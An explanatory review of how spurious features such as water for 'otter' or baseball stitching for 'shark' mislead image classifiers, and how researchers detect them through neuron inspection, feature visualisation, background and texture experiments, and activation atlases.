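# Spurious features in image classifiers and how they are detected by inspecting neurons

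## What spurious features are and how a classifier's units are inspected

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "otter" or "daisy". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train a network by feeding it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the labels. They don't specify what an otter looks like, so anything in the pictures that helps to predict a label can become evidence for it. For example, if many training photographs of otters contain water, the network may come to associate water with the class, and its accuracy may then drop on otters out of the water (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Spuriosity Rankings*).

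Water is a spurious feature here because the classifier uses it as evidence for "otter" even though it isn't part of an otter. Such features are easy to overlook because developers usually test a classifier on pictures from the same source as the training pictures. The test pictures also contain water, so the classifier labels them correctly. One way to find out what those correct labels depend on is to examine the network's units, the small detectors whose outputs feed into the final answer.

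Much of this research uses ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images per class and 50,000 more for validation. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several objects. For example, a photograph labelled "car wheel" usually also shows most of the car.

### Core, spurious and harmful features

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature of a class as a visual feature that is always part of the object the class names. A spurious feature is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid".

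They chose this wording after an earlier definition failed. In their first studies, they told crowd workers that a feature was spurious if removing it would not change what the object is. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog whose legs are out of view is still a dog. Under the revised definition, limbs are core because they belong to the object, whether or not anyone needs them to recognise it.

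Other researchers define the terms statistically. In *DDB* (2025), core features causally determine the correct label, while spurious features correlate with it because of peculiarities of the dataset. Its example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train classifiers for blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature, but most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also correlate with the label. Singla and Feizi give a similar formal definition, in which the spurious feature and the label are statistically independent once the core feature is known. They call this definition incomplete because it ignores other confounding factors. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of what the paper calls shortcut features.

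For most ImageNet classes, the two approaches will pick out the same things. They differ on a case like gender in CelebA, which is not a separate item next to the hair that a person could point to. Singla and Feizi concede that their method may miss such "non-spatial" signals. The large practical advantage of the definition by parts of the object is that a person can apply it by looking at a picture.

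Calling a feature spurious in this sense does not show that it causes harm, so *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter sequence. Let C_k be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S the set of all images that contain a given feature.

- The feature is *correlated* with the class if it occurs frequently with the object but also occurs without it. Both the overlap of C_k and S and the part of S outside C_k contain images.
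- It is *spurious* if the classifier has picked it up as a feature of class k.
- It is *harmful* if the feature alone is enough to trigger class k in an image where the object is absent.

Taken literally, the set condition for a correlated feature is very weak, because almost any two everyday things appear together in some photograph and apart in another. The definition therefore depends mainly on the word "frequently", and Neuhaus and colleagues say that a proper definition is difficult. Whether a spurious feature is harmful is much more clearly defined, because anyone can test it by finding pictures of the feature without the object and running the classifier on them. A spurious feature that is not harmful by this test may be fairly innocent, since people also use context to become more confident about what they see.

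In this scheme, a spurious feature can cause two kinds of error, and the same feature can cause both. In a *spurious class extension*, the classifier assigns a class to images that do not contain its object, as when it labels an empty bird feeder "hummingbird". The test set may contain no empty feeders, so test accuracy may not drop, and the error is likely to appear only once the classifier is in use. In a *spurious shared feature*, two classes share a cue, but one has more training images with it. Jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains "fireboat". These errors can show up in ordinary testing.

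Each of these labels applies to a feature only in relation to a class. For example, Moayeri and colleagues found that neuron 595 in the network they examined responds to flowers. This feature is core for the class "daisy", where the flower is the object, but spurious for "monarch butterfly", where the flower is what the butterfly is sitting on. Most of the spurious features they identified in ImageNet (63.8%) were core for some other class.

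The overlap can reverse the usual effect of a spurious cue, which is to raise accuracy on images that contain it. For "car wheel", the cue is the metal body of the car. Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over many models, was 54.2% lower on the wheel images with the most car in them than on those with the least. The car body is also a core feature of ImageNet's several car classes, so the models predict one of those instead. Some of these errors are arguably fair descriptions of the photograph, since it does show a car.

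### Look-alike cues

The definitions so far cover cues that occur together with an object. A look-alike cue instead sets off a detector because it resembles part of the object. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a unit that responds mostly to the texture of dog fur. An image of a spoon in the dataset also activates the unit because the spoon's texture and colour are close enough to fur, even though spoons have no particular tendency to appear with dogs. The stitching on a baseball is another look-alike cue, since it can resemble a shark's teeth.

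The distinction matters when looking for faults. Fur is part of a dog, so a person sorting units into core and spurious will correctly label the fur unit as core, and the spoon problem will remain. The remedies also differ. More photographs of otters on land would weaken the link between otters and water, but more photographs of dogs would do little to fix the spoon problem. The two kinds can also overlap. Some hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers occur with hummingbirds, so a feeder may activate the class partly by association and partly by resemblance.

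### From units to class scores

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Most of the evidence on single units comes from convolutional networks, in which each layer applies a set of detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and a third for the detectors, or channels. Each number is an activation, which measures how strongly one detector responds at one position. Detectors in early layers tend to respond to edges, and those in later layers to more complex shapes and parts of objects. A unit is one channel or, in a layer whose output is no longer arranged by position, a single neuron.

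The most useful layer for finding spurious features is the penultimate one, directly before the class scores. Many convolutional networks compute it by averaging each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) makes use of this step. Here, "neuron" means one of these numbers. ResNet-50, a standard network used throughout this literature, has 2,048 of them.

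The network then computes a raw score for every class, the logit, as a weighted sum:

logit_k = Σ_j (w_kj × a_j) + b_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_kj is the weight that connects neuron j to class k, and b_k is the bias, a constant for each class. The product w_kj × a_j is the neuron's contribution to the class. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on a photograph, a weight of 0.5 to "otter" and a weight of −0.25 to "beaver". It adds 1 to the logit for "otter" and subtracts 0.5 from the logit for "beaver". Since the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions and the bias, one can see directly whether a water neuron supplies most of the score for "otter".

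A neuron's contribution to a class's logit doesn't show what in the picture activated the neuron, so people have to look at images to find out. It also doesn't determine how the neuron affects the class's probability. The network computes probabilities from the logits of all the classes together, so a neuron that raises one class's logit can still lower that class's probability if it raises another class's logit by more.

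In earlier layers no such exact sum exists. The layers between an early unit and the logits are nonlinear, and the effect of one unit depends on the other units' activations, so researchers estimate it. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues multiply the unit's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output would rise if the activation rose slightly. They say there is reason to think that no current answer to this problem is quite right. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, point out that this product is prone to noise because it relies on the gradient at a single point. Their standard method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients over several steps, ten in their case, and its estimates add up to the output. They applied it to ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

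Melander and colleagues also stress that, at every layer, a strongly active unit can lower the score of a class. Activation shows only that the unit has responded, so one needs its contribution to know whether the response raised or lowered the score. A more direct check is ablation, in which a researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value and observes how the prediction changes.

### Three views of a unit

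A contribution tells the researcher which neurons to look at. To find out what a neuron responds to, people combine three kinds of picture.

The first method is to look at a unit's top-activating images, the photographs in the dataset on which it responds most strongly. These are real images and easy to collect, but photographs that share one thing usually share several. *Feature Visualization* shows units whose top images suggest one reading and allow another, with captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Animal faces—or snouts?" This ambiguity makes spurious features hard to detect, because five photographs of otters in water don't show whether the unit responds to the otter or to the water.

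A heat map narrows this down by marking where in each image the unit is active. It is easy to make for a neuron in the penultimate layer, because the neuron's value is the average of a map of activations. Singla and Feizi take that map, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and lay it on top, so that red marks the strongest response. In one of their examples, the top images show ground, water and sky, and the heat map shows that the neuron responds to the ground. The map is blurry because it has to be enlarged, and when two things overlap it may cover both. Because of the rescaling, it also shows only where in an image a neuron is most active, not how active it is.

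Feature visualisation makes a new image. A program starts from noise, a plain grey picture or an existing photograph, calculates how each pixel would have to change to increase the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that this separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds to water, for example, the procedure adds an otter only if an otter also raises the activation.

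One of Singla and Feizi's examples shows why the third view is useful. The photograph shows a cougar and some wires, and the heat map covers both, so the neuron could be a cougar detector. When Singla and Feizi changed the image to increase the neuron's activation, the result indicated that the neuron responds to the wires. Wires are not part of a cougar, so the feature is spurious for that class.

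The starting image affects what a visualisation can prove. Singla and Feizi start from the top-activating photographs and allow large changes, which amplifies whatever the neuron responds to in a scene that already contains it. Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniform grey image and keep the changes small. If a feeder appears without a bird and the classifier confidently labels the picture "hummingbird", they take that as a strong sign that the feature is harmful. This evidence is not conclusive, because the picture is artificial and the classifier might treat a real feeder differently.

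Visualisation can also be ambiguous, because it tends to show one extreme example of what may be a varied set. For the fur unit, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and forced them to differ, some had no eyes at all, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. The dataset images, including the one of a spoon, broadly confirmed this. Images optimised for another unit in the same network showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. Such a unit is hard to label "core" or "spurious", because the right label depends on which of those things is in the picture.

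Polysemantic units are one reason to examine combinations of units instead of single ones. A combination is a weighted sum of activations, and it can be visualised or matched with its top images as a single unit can. There are infinitely many combinations, so good ones are hard to choose. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

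### Robust models

Feature visualisation, applied without precautions to an ordinary network, mostly produces noise in the form of fine, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem to be closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

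There are two ways around this. The first is to constrain the optimisation, for instance by penalising fine detail or by shifting and rotating the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that withstand these constraints remain. *Feature Visualization* reports that weak constraints leave noise, while strong ones, which pull the result towards realistic photographs, bring back the misleading correlations that visualisation was meant to remove.

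The second is to change the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average error on the training images small. Adversarial training makes a harder demand. For every training image a program searches for the small change that increases the error most, and the weights have to keep the error small even then:

minimise the average of [ max over small δ of error(x + δ, y) ]

where x is the image, y its label and δ the change to the pixels. The result is a robust model. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, observed early on that the gradients of such models line up with things people perceive in the image, such as edges. Feature visualisation follows gradients, so it benefits directly.

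In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared robust and ordinary ResNet-50 networks. They altered starting pictures to maximise single neurons in the penultimate layer, with no other constraints on the result. With the ordinary network, the images often still resembled the starting picture or contained abstract patterns. With the robust one, they showed recognisable features, and a given neuron produced the same concept from different starting pictures. The concept also appeared in the test images that activated the neuron most, which is good evidence that it was not an artefact of the visualisation. The researchers argue that because people ignore tiny changes to pixels, a network that has to ignore them too is pushed towards features that people also use.

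Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more mathematical account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Real photographs occupy a thin region in the space of all possible pixel patterns. If a model is more sensitive to changes that stay within that region than to changes that leave it, its gradients lie close to the region, and following them turns one plausible picture into another. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, this difference in sensitivity is equivalent to the gradients lying close to the region. They also find that more robustness is not always better, because too little or too much affects both the gradients' alignment with human perception and the model's accuracy.

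Srinivas and colleagues argue that, in theory, the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight whatever carries information about the label. They note that with many diverse classes, the background can carry such information. Readable gradients should then show an informative background as readily as the object, which would make them useful for detecting spurious features.

Robust models are less accurate, however, and few people would deploy one for its own sake. The robust ResNet-50 that Neuhaus and colleagues inspected classifies 57.4% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 84.8% for a newer ordinary network they tested, though part of that gap is due to the newer design. *Corner Cases* (2025) recounts that Moayeri and coauthors found, in separate work, that adversarial training increases a model's reliance on spurious features. A robust model may therefore make a cue look more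 important than it is in the classifiers people use, so a spurious feature found in one is best treated as a candidate until someone has tested it on ordinary models. Neuhaus and colleagues ran such tests and report that most of the spurious features they found carried over to a wide range of classifiers.

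## Experiments that alter texture, background and context

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses a cue is to change the cue in the image and see whether the classifier's output changes. This doesn't require access to the network's units, so researchers can run the same test on people and on networks of very different designs.

### Texture against shape

A network could recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. To find out which, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested convolutional networks on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but this may have been because they had been trained only on photographs. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface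 patterns of another, to produce, for example, a cat with elephant skin.

They started from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the study classified every one of these correctly. The researchers combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict pictures. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score ignores answers that match neither cue:

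shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are strongly biased towards texture.

They traced the bias to the training data. When they repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label, a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs seems to require much less information about shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70% of the validation photographs.

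A network that relies on texture isn't necessarily relying on a spurious feature, since a texture such as fur is part of a cat. But it is more likely to respond to look-alike cues, such as a spoon that activates a fur detector.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the transferred "texture" also contains colour and pieces of contour, and that style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object, which gives the networks more texture to use. The icons that people clicked on showed outlines, which may have made people more likely to choose by shape.

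Their own experiment suppresses one cue at a time. A smoothing filter that preserves edges weakens texture, converting the picture to grey removes colour, and cutting it into a grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts shape. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and the version here is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a set of patches.

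| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

By this measure, ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, and better training reduces that dependence considerably. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

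The two designs can give conflicting results for the same network because one measures which cue wins a conflict and the other measures how much performance drops when a cue is removed. Suppose that fur adds 3 to the logit for "cat", the outline adds 2, and the strongest rival class has a logit of 1. Without the fur, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1, so texture looks unimportant. If elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 3 to "elephant", the network outputs "elephant", and texture looks decisive. The two teams also define the cues differently, and some of what Geirhos and colleagues transferred as texture would count as local shape for Burgert and colleagues. Both sets of results are compatible with a network that depends heavily on small-scale detail.

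The suppression test has weaknesses. By the team's measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of a picture's shape information, while the smoothing filter left about half of its texture. The shuffle therefore removed more of what it targeted, which may explain part of the difference between 27.6% and 79.5%. Also, most of the test photographs were ones a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, weakening the texture reduced accuracy more than it did on the test photographs, to 62% of the original level on average, although local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes.

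Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both studies for relying on ratios. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, on average. They still chose texture more often than shape, but most answers matched neither cue. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still uses a version of this design, and finds that standard vision networks favour texture and that guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape.

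### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are a clearer case of a spurious feature, since they are not part of the object. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which could lower accuracy by themselves. The researchers therefore compared two sets of pasted pictures, one with backgrounds from the object's own class and one with backgrounds from random classes.

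A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 82.3% accurate on the first set and 76.3% accurate on the second. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points across the ImageNet-trained networks, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training data explained much of the difference.

Backgrounds alone also carry a lot of information. After training on pictures without the object, networks correctly labelled about 40–50% of test pictures, compared with 11% for random guessing. The researchers also searched for the most damaging background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background made a network label 52% of non-insect objects "insect".

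They also report that a network classified about 35% of the test photographs correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object had a random background. They conclude that the network needed the original background in these cases. That conclusion may be too strong, because the new background could have misled the network even if it did not need the old one.

More accurate networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds nearly eliminated this loss, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs.

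Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured the mismatch between object and background on a graded scale instead of only comparing matching backgrounds with random ones. They removed the original object from each of 1,137 scenes and inserted objects from 918 classes. They defined the distance between the new and original objects' classes by how much the two classes' weights differed in the final layers of ten networks. In all 35 models tested, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily with distance, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs.

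This is an average. A minority of backgrounds had the opposite effect, and these were more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature. The steady decline also depends on the measure of distance. When Bersch and colleagues used a hierarchy of word meanings instead, the curve had a different shape.

### Context in multimodal models

Multimodal language models take images and text as input and answer in text. They learn from far more varied material than ImageNet, which might make them less dependent on context. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models, the newest being Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from February 2026.

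For each kind of object, GPT-4 generates an initial list of 32 things that often appear with it. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they show each of these cues. The researchers ask the tested model whether the object is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking, and keep the cue that makes the largest difference to its answers.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of photographs with the cue and 67.6% of those without it. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B were 96.9% and 86.4%. Cues also caused false alarms. In ImageNet photographs without the object, Qwen3.5-9B reported it 18.8% of the time when the cue was present and 1.9% when it was absent. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 5.2% and 0.2%. The strongest cue for "bird" in one open model, LLaVA, was a feeder, similar to the hummingbird error in ImageNet classifiers.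 Naming the strongest cue in the prompt did little to help three of the models.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of a typical cue, because the method picks the largest of many differences, though Hosseini and colleagues report that the gaps exceed those from a random baseline. A more serious problem is that most of the comparisons use different natural photographs. A fire hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or harder to see than one on a street, so the missing street may not be the only reason for an error.

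In a further test, the researchers removed the patches that contained the object before the model processed the picture. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO scenes with the cue, compared with 15.1% of scenes without it. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) uses generated counterfactual pictures to isolate the influence of objects that often occur together, and finds that mainstream multimodal models are susceptible to this influence to varying degrees.

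Not every error comes from context. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 variants of CLIP, describes a jaguar misclassified as a cheetah even though the model's attention was on the animal. In another example, the model relies on the surrounding water to correctly identify a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams.

Multimodal models therefore also depend on context, at least those released up to early 2026. These studies do not include the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much the problem has shrunk since.

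### Noise in the object and in the background

Another way to alter a region is to cover it with random noise. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset built for this. It contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. Crowd workers outlined the object in each photograph and any of 18 attributes the object showed, such as wheels or floppy ears.

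The researchers added noise either to the object or to the background and measured accuracy in both cases. Some networks tolerate noise better than others, so they divided the difference by the largest difference possible at the network's average accuracy:

relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise in the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise in the object, and ā the average of the two. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the result is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A higher value means the network depends more on the object relative to the background.

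Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group, well below those of standard ResNets. The size of the perturbations used in training made little difference. The adversarially trained networks were also among those that lost the most accuracy when the researchers greyed out the background entirely. Xiao and colleagues had also found that adversarial training did not reduce the background gap. The RIVAL10 results are another reason to test background cues found in an adversarially trained model on standard models too.

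Moayeri and colleagues also made heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. On average, these overlapped with the object about as much in every model, even though the models responded very differently to noise. A heat map that highlights the object is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the background.

If changing only one thing in an image lowers accuracy, that is good evidence that the network relies on it. But someone has to choose what to change. Adding noise to a whole background can't show whether the network was using the water or the sky, although Singla and Feizi narrowed this down by adding noise to regions marked by single neurons. SpurLens uses a language model to propose cues, but it can test only the proposed cues that its detector can find. A language model would be unlikely to list baseball stitching among things seen near sharks, for example. The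 experiments also don't show which units carry the cue.

RIVAL10 offers a first step towards answering that question because its outlines of attributes can be used to check what a neuron's heat map covers. For each neuron in a robust ResNet-50, Moayeri and colleagues took the ten training images from each class that activated it most. They measured how much the neuron's heat map overlapped each attribute's outline by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. For each attribute, they chose the neuron with the highest average overlap and then checked it on separate test images.

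This worked well within a class in the cases they examined. The neuron they had matched to dogs' floppy ears still overlapped with the ears in new photographs of dogs, by more than 0.5 on average, and they saw the same pattern for car wheels. It failed when they ignored class and chose neurons from the top images of the whole dataset. The heat maps still looked reasonable, but the neurons' activations did not separate images with the attribute from images without it. With this method, a neuron's label can be trusted only for the class in which someone has checked it.

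## Case studies in which a visualisation exposed a misleading cue

Visualisations can suggest misleading cues that few people would think of testing. In the cases below, researchers looked at pictures generated from a network, or at the images that activated its units, and noticed something that didn't belong to the class. In most cases they then tested whether it misled the network.

### Dumbbells with arms

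In an early case from Google, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) used feature visualisation to generate pictures of whole classes instead of single units. The pictures had to share some statistical properties with natural images, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels.

The pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the training set may have contained no dumbbell without an arm holding it.

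A rule about neighbouring pixels would not by itself produce an arm, so arms probably raised the score for "dumbbell", which makes them a spurious feature of the class. The pictures don't show whether arms are also a harmful feature, because none of them shows an arm without a dumbbell. Mordvintsev and colleagues don't report testing this or checking the training photographs, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

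### How an activation atlas works

A visualisation of a class shows features that raise its score, but not how the network distinguishes it from a similar class. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) developed a method for comparing similar classes in this way. They applied it to InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Because the network rarely uses a neuron in isolation, they visualised combinations of neurons that were active together on real images.

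They built the atlas of a layer in five steps:

1. They ran a million randomly chosen training images through the network. For each image they picked one position at random, away from the edges, and recorded the activation of every channel there. The result is an activation vector, a list of up to several hundred numbers that describes the layer's response to one patch of one image.
2. A program called UMAP placed the million vectors on a flat map so that similar vectors tend to lie close together.
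3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. They used feature visualisation to generate a picture for each average.
5. They estimated how much each cell contributes to each class.

In the fourth step, the program searches for an image whose activation vector h matches the cell's average vector v. It maximises

(h · v) × cos(h, v)^n

An image could make the first factor large by activating a few channels very strongly. The second factor is largest when the channels have the same proportions in h as in v, so it favours the right mixture over strong activation. The exponent n sets how much weight the second factor gets.

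The fifth step uses the product of activation and gradient described earlier:

contribution to class k = Σ_j h_j × (∂logit_k / ∂h_j)

Carter and colleagues calculated this for each vector in its own image and averaged the results over the cell. In the early layers, the averages are so small that the top classes are fairly arbitrary.

In the atlas of a middle layer, some regions show animal heads, fur or legs, and others show bare ground, water, fruit, lettering or people. Several regions suggest possible spurious features. The water cells contribute to "starfish" and "sea lion", although no animal is visible in them, and the cells with people contribute to "hammer", "flute" and "basketball". Windows contribute to both "fireboat" and "streetcar", which the network can then distinguish by the water around a fireboat and the buildings around a streetcar. Carter and colleagues did not test what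 happens when these cues appear without the object.

### Three pairs of similar classes

The comparison of two classes included the activation vectors that contribute strongly to either one. The plot placed vectors horizontally by the difference between their two contributions and grouped similar vectors vertically. The comparison also included vectors that contributed more to some third class. Excluding them might have removed fish, for example, which are evidence for "snorkel" but may be stronger evidence for a class of fish.

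Carter and colleagues compared visualisations of the classes "snorkel" and "scuba diver". The snorkel side showed clear tubes, and the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic that also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". They pasted something similar into a photograph labelled "snorkel" and checked how the scores changed. They concluded that the network seems to use its steam locomotive detectors to identify a diver's air tanks.

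The second pair was "grey whale" and "great white shark". Carter (2019), in a Google post of the same title, reports that the atlas for the shark class showed the expected water and triangular fins, but also something like a baseball. The proposed explanation is that a baseball's red stitching resembles a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

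Pasting in a baseball raised the score for "great white shark", which suggests that the network itself links baseballs with sharks' mouths and that the link is not just a product of averaging in the atlas. Each cell of an atlas is an average, so a cell that mixed vectors from baseballs with vectors from sharks' mouths would contribute to both classes even if the network kept the two apart. If the network had kept them apart, adding a baseball should not have raised the shark score.

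One difference between "frying pan" and "wok" was the food. Noodles appeared on the wok side of the plot and also contributed strongly to "carbonara". A patch of noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores for their classes, which fits the noodles' position closer to the middle of the plot. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set has more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles.

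The noodles are a co-occurring cue, since they don't look like any part of a wok. The locomotive and the baseball are look-alike cues, since neither tends to appear with divers or sharks. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a post by two of the co-authors, singles out the noodles because they are correlated with the correct answer but don't cause it. The post compares this to fairness and bias problems, where a model may rely on a similar correlation.

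### The patch test

One edited photograph per comparison is weak evidence, so Carter and colleagues ran a larger test. For each comparison, they took ten patches, including the one already described, and pasted them into 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the top class to the intended one in about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 with the most effective size and the best of the four corners. Choosing the best placement afterwards inflates the rate, so the lower figure is the fairer estimate.

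A patch could also work just by hiding part of the whale, since "great white shark" is probably the classifier's close second choice for many photographs of whales. As a control, the researchers compared each patch with one made of random noise, which covers the photograph without adding the cue.

OpenAI reports that a co-occurring cue, noodles in the corner of the image, misled the network 45% of the time. Look-alike patches, which exploited a detector shared between two classes, were often more effective, and some worked 93% of the time.

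These rates apply to the chosen patches, not to the network in general. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the article presents three of them. It stresses that not every comparison reveals such a patch, that pasting the object shown in an atlas picture into a photograph sometimes has no effect, and that the tests covered only one model. A case study like this can prove that a flaw exists, because one reproducible error is enough, but it can't show how common such flaws are.

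Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, built a program that looks for natural images that make a classifier err when pasted into other images. Without human help, it reproduced patches from earlier work and found hundreds of other easily described weaknesses in an ImageNet classifier. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports using the same method to look for replacements for every known ImageNet attack of this type. The method found working patches in every case, and in most cases their features were similar to the original ones. Other researchers have designed patches from logical descriptions of single neurons.

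The 2023 paper adds that such patches are harder to find for dissimilar classes, which fits the atlas examples. A frying pan already looks much like a wok, so the noodles only need to shift the classifier's scores slightly to change the label. The classifier would more likely label a photograph of noodles alone "carbonara".

The atlas also doesn't identify the neuron that responds to baseballs, because each picture represents an averaged combination of all the channels in a layer. A badly chosen grid can hide features in the averages, and the layout can change considerably with the program's settings. Combinations missing from the sampled images can't appear in the atlas.

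### Units for cars, cats and dogs

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined single units of the same network and the weights that connect them. The weights of one car-detecting unit in a middle layer show that it combines earlier detectors for windows in the upper part of the region it covers with detectors for wheels in the lower part. Windows and wheels are parts of a car, so this unit relies on core features. But the same method could expose a spurious feature, because the weights show which earlier detectors feed into a unit. This interpretation can also be strictly tested, because it predicts what will change when the weights are edited.

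The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and believe it lets the network use fewer units. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still recover which of the two was present. One would expect errors on a photograph of a dog in front of a car, but Olah and colleagues don't report testing one.

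Olah and colleagues also discuss the unit mentioned earlier whose optimised images showed both cats and cars. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and seems to have several independent triggers. They reject the explanation that it responds to a look-alike cue, such as headlights resembling eyes, because the visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than some subtle feature that all of these share.

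The same question arises for the detector of teeth and stitching. According to Carter and colleagues, it responds to both because they look alike. If they are right, other jagged red and white patterns should also raise the score for "great white shark". If the detector instead has two independent triggers, such patterns should have little effect, and the baseball's effect would be a sign that the unit is polysemantic. Patches that show stitching without a ball could help distinguish the two explanations.

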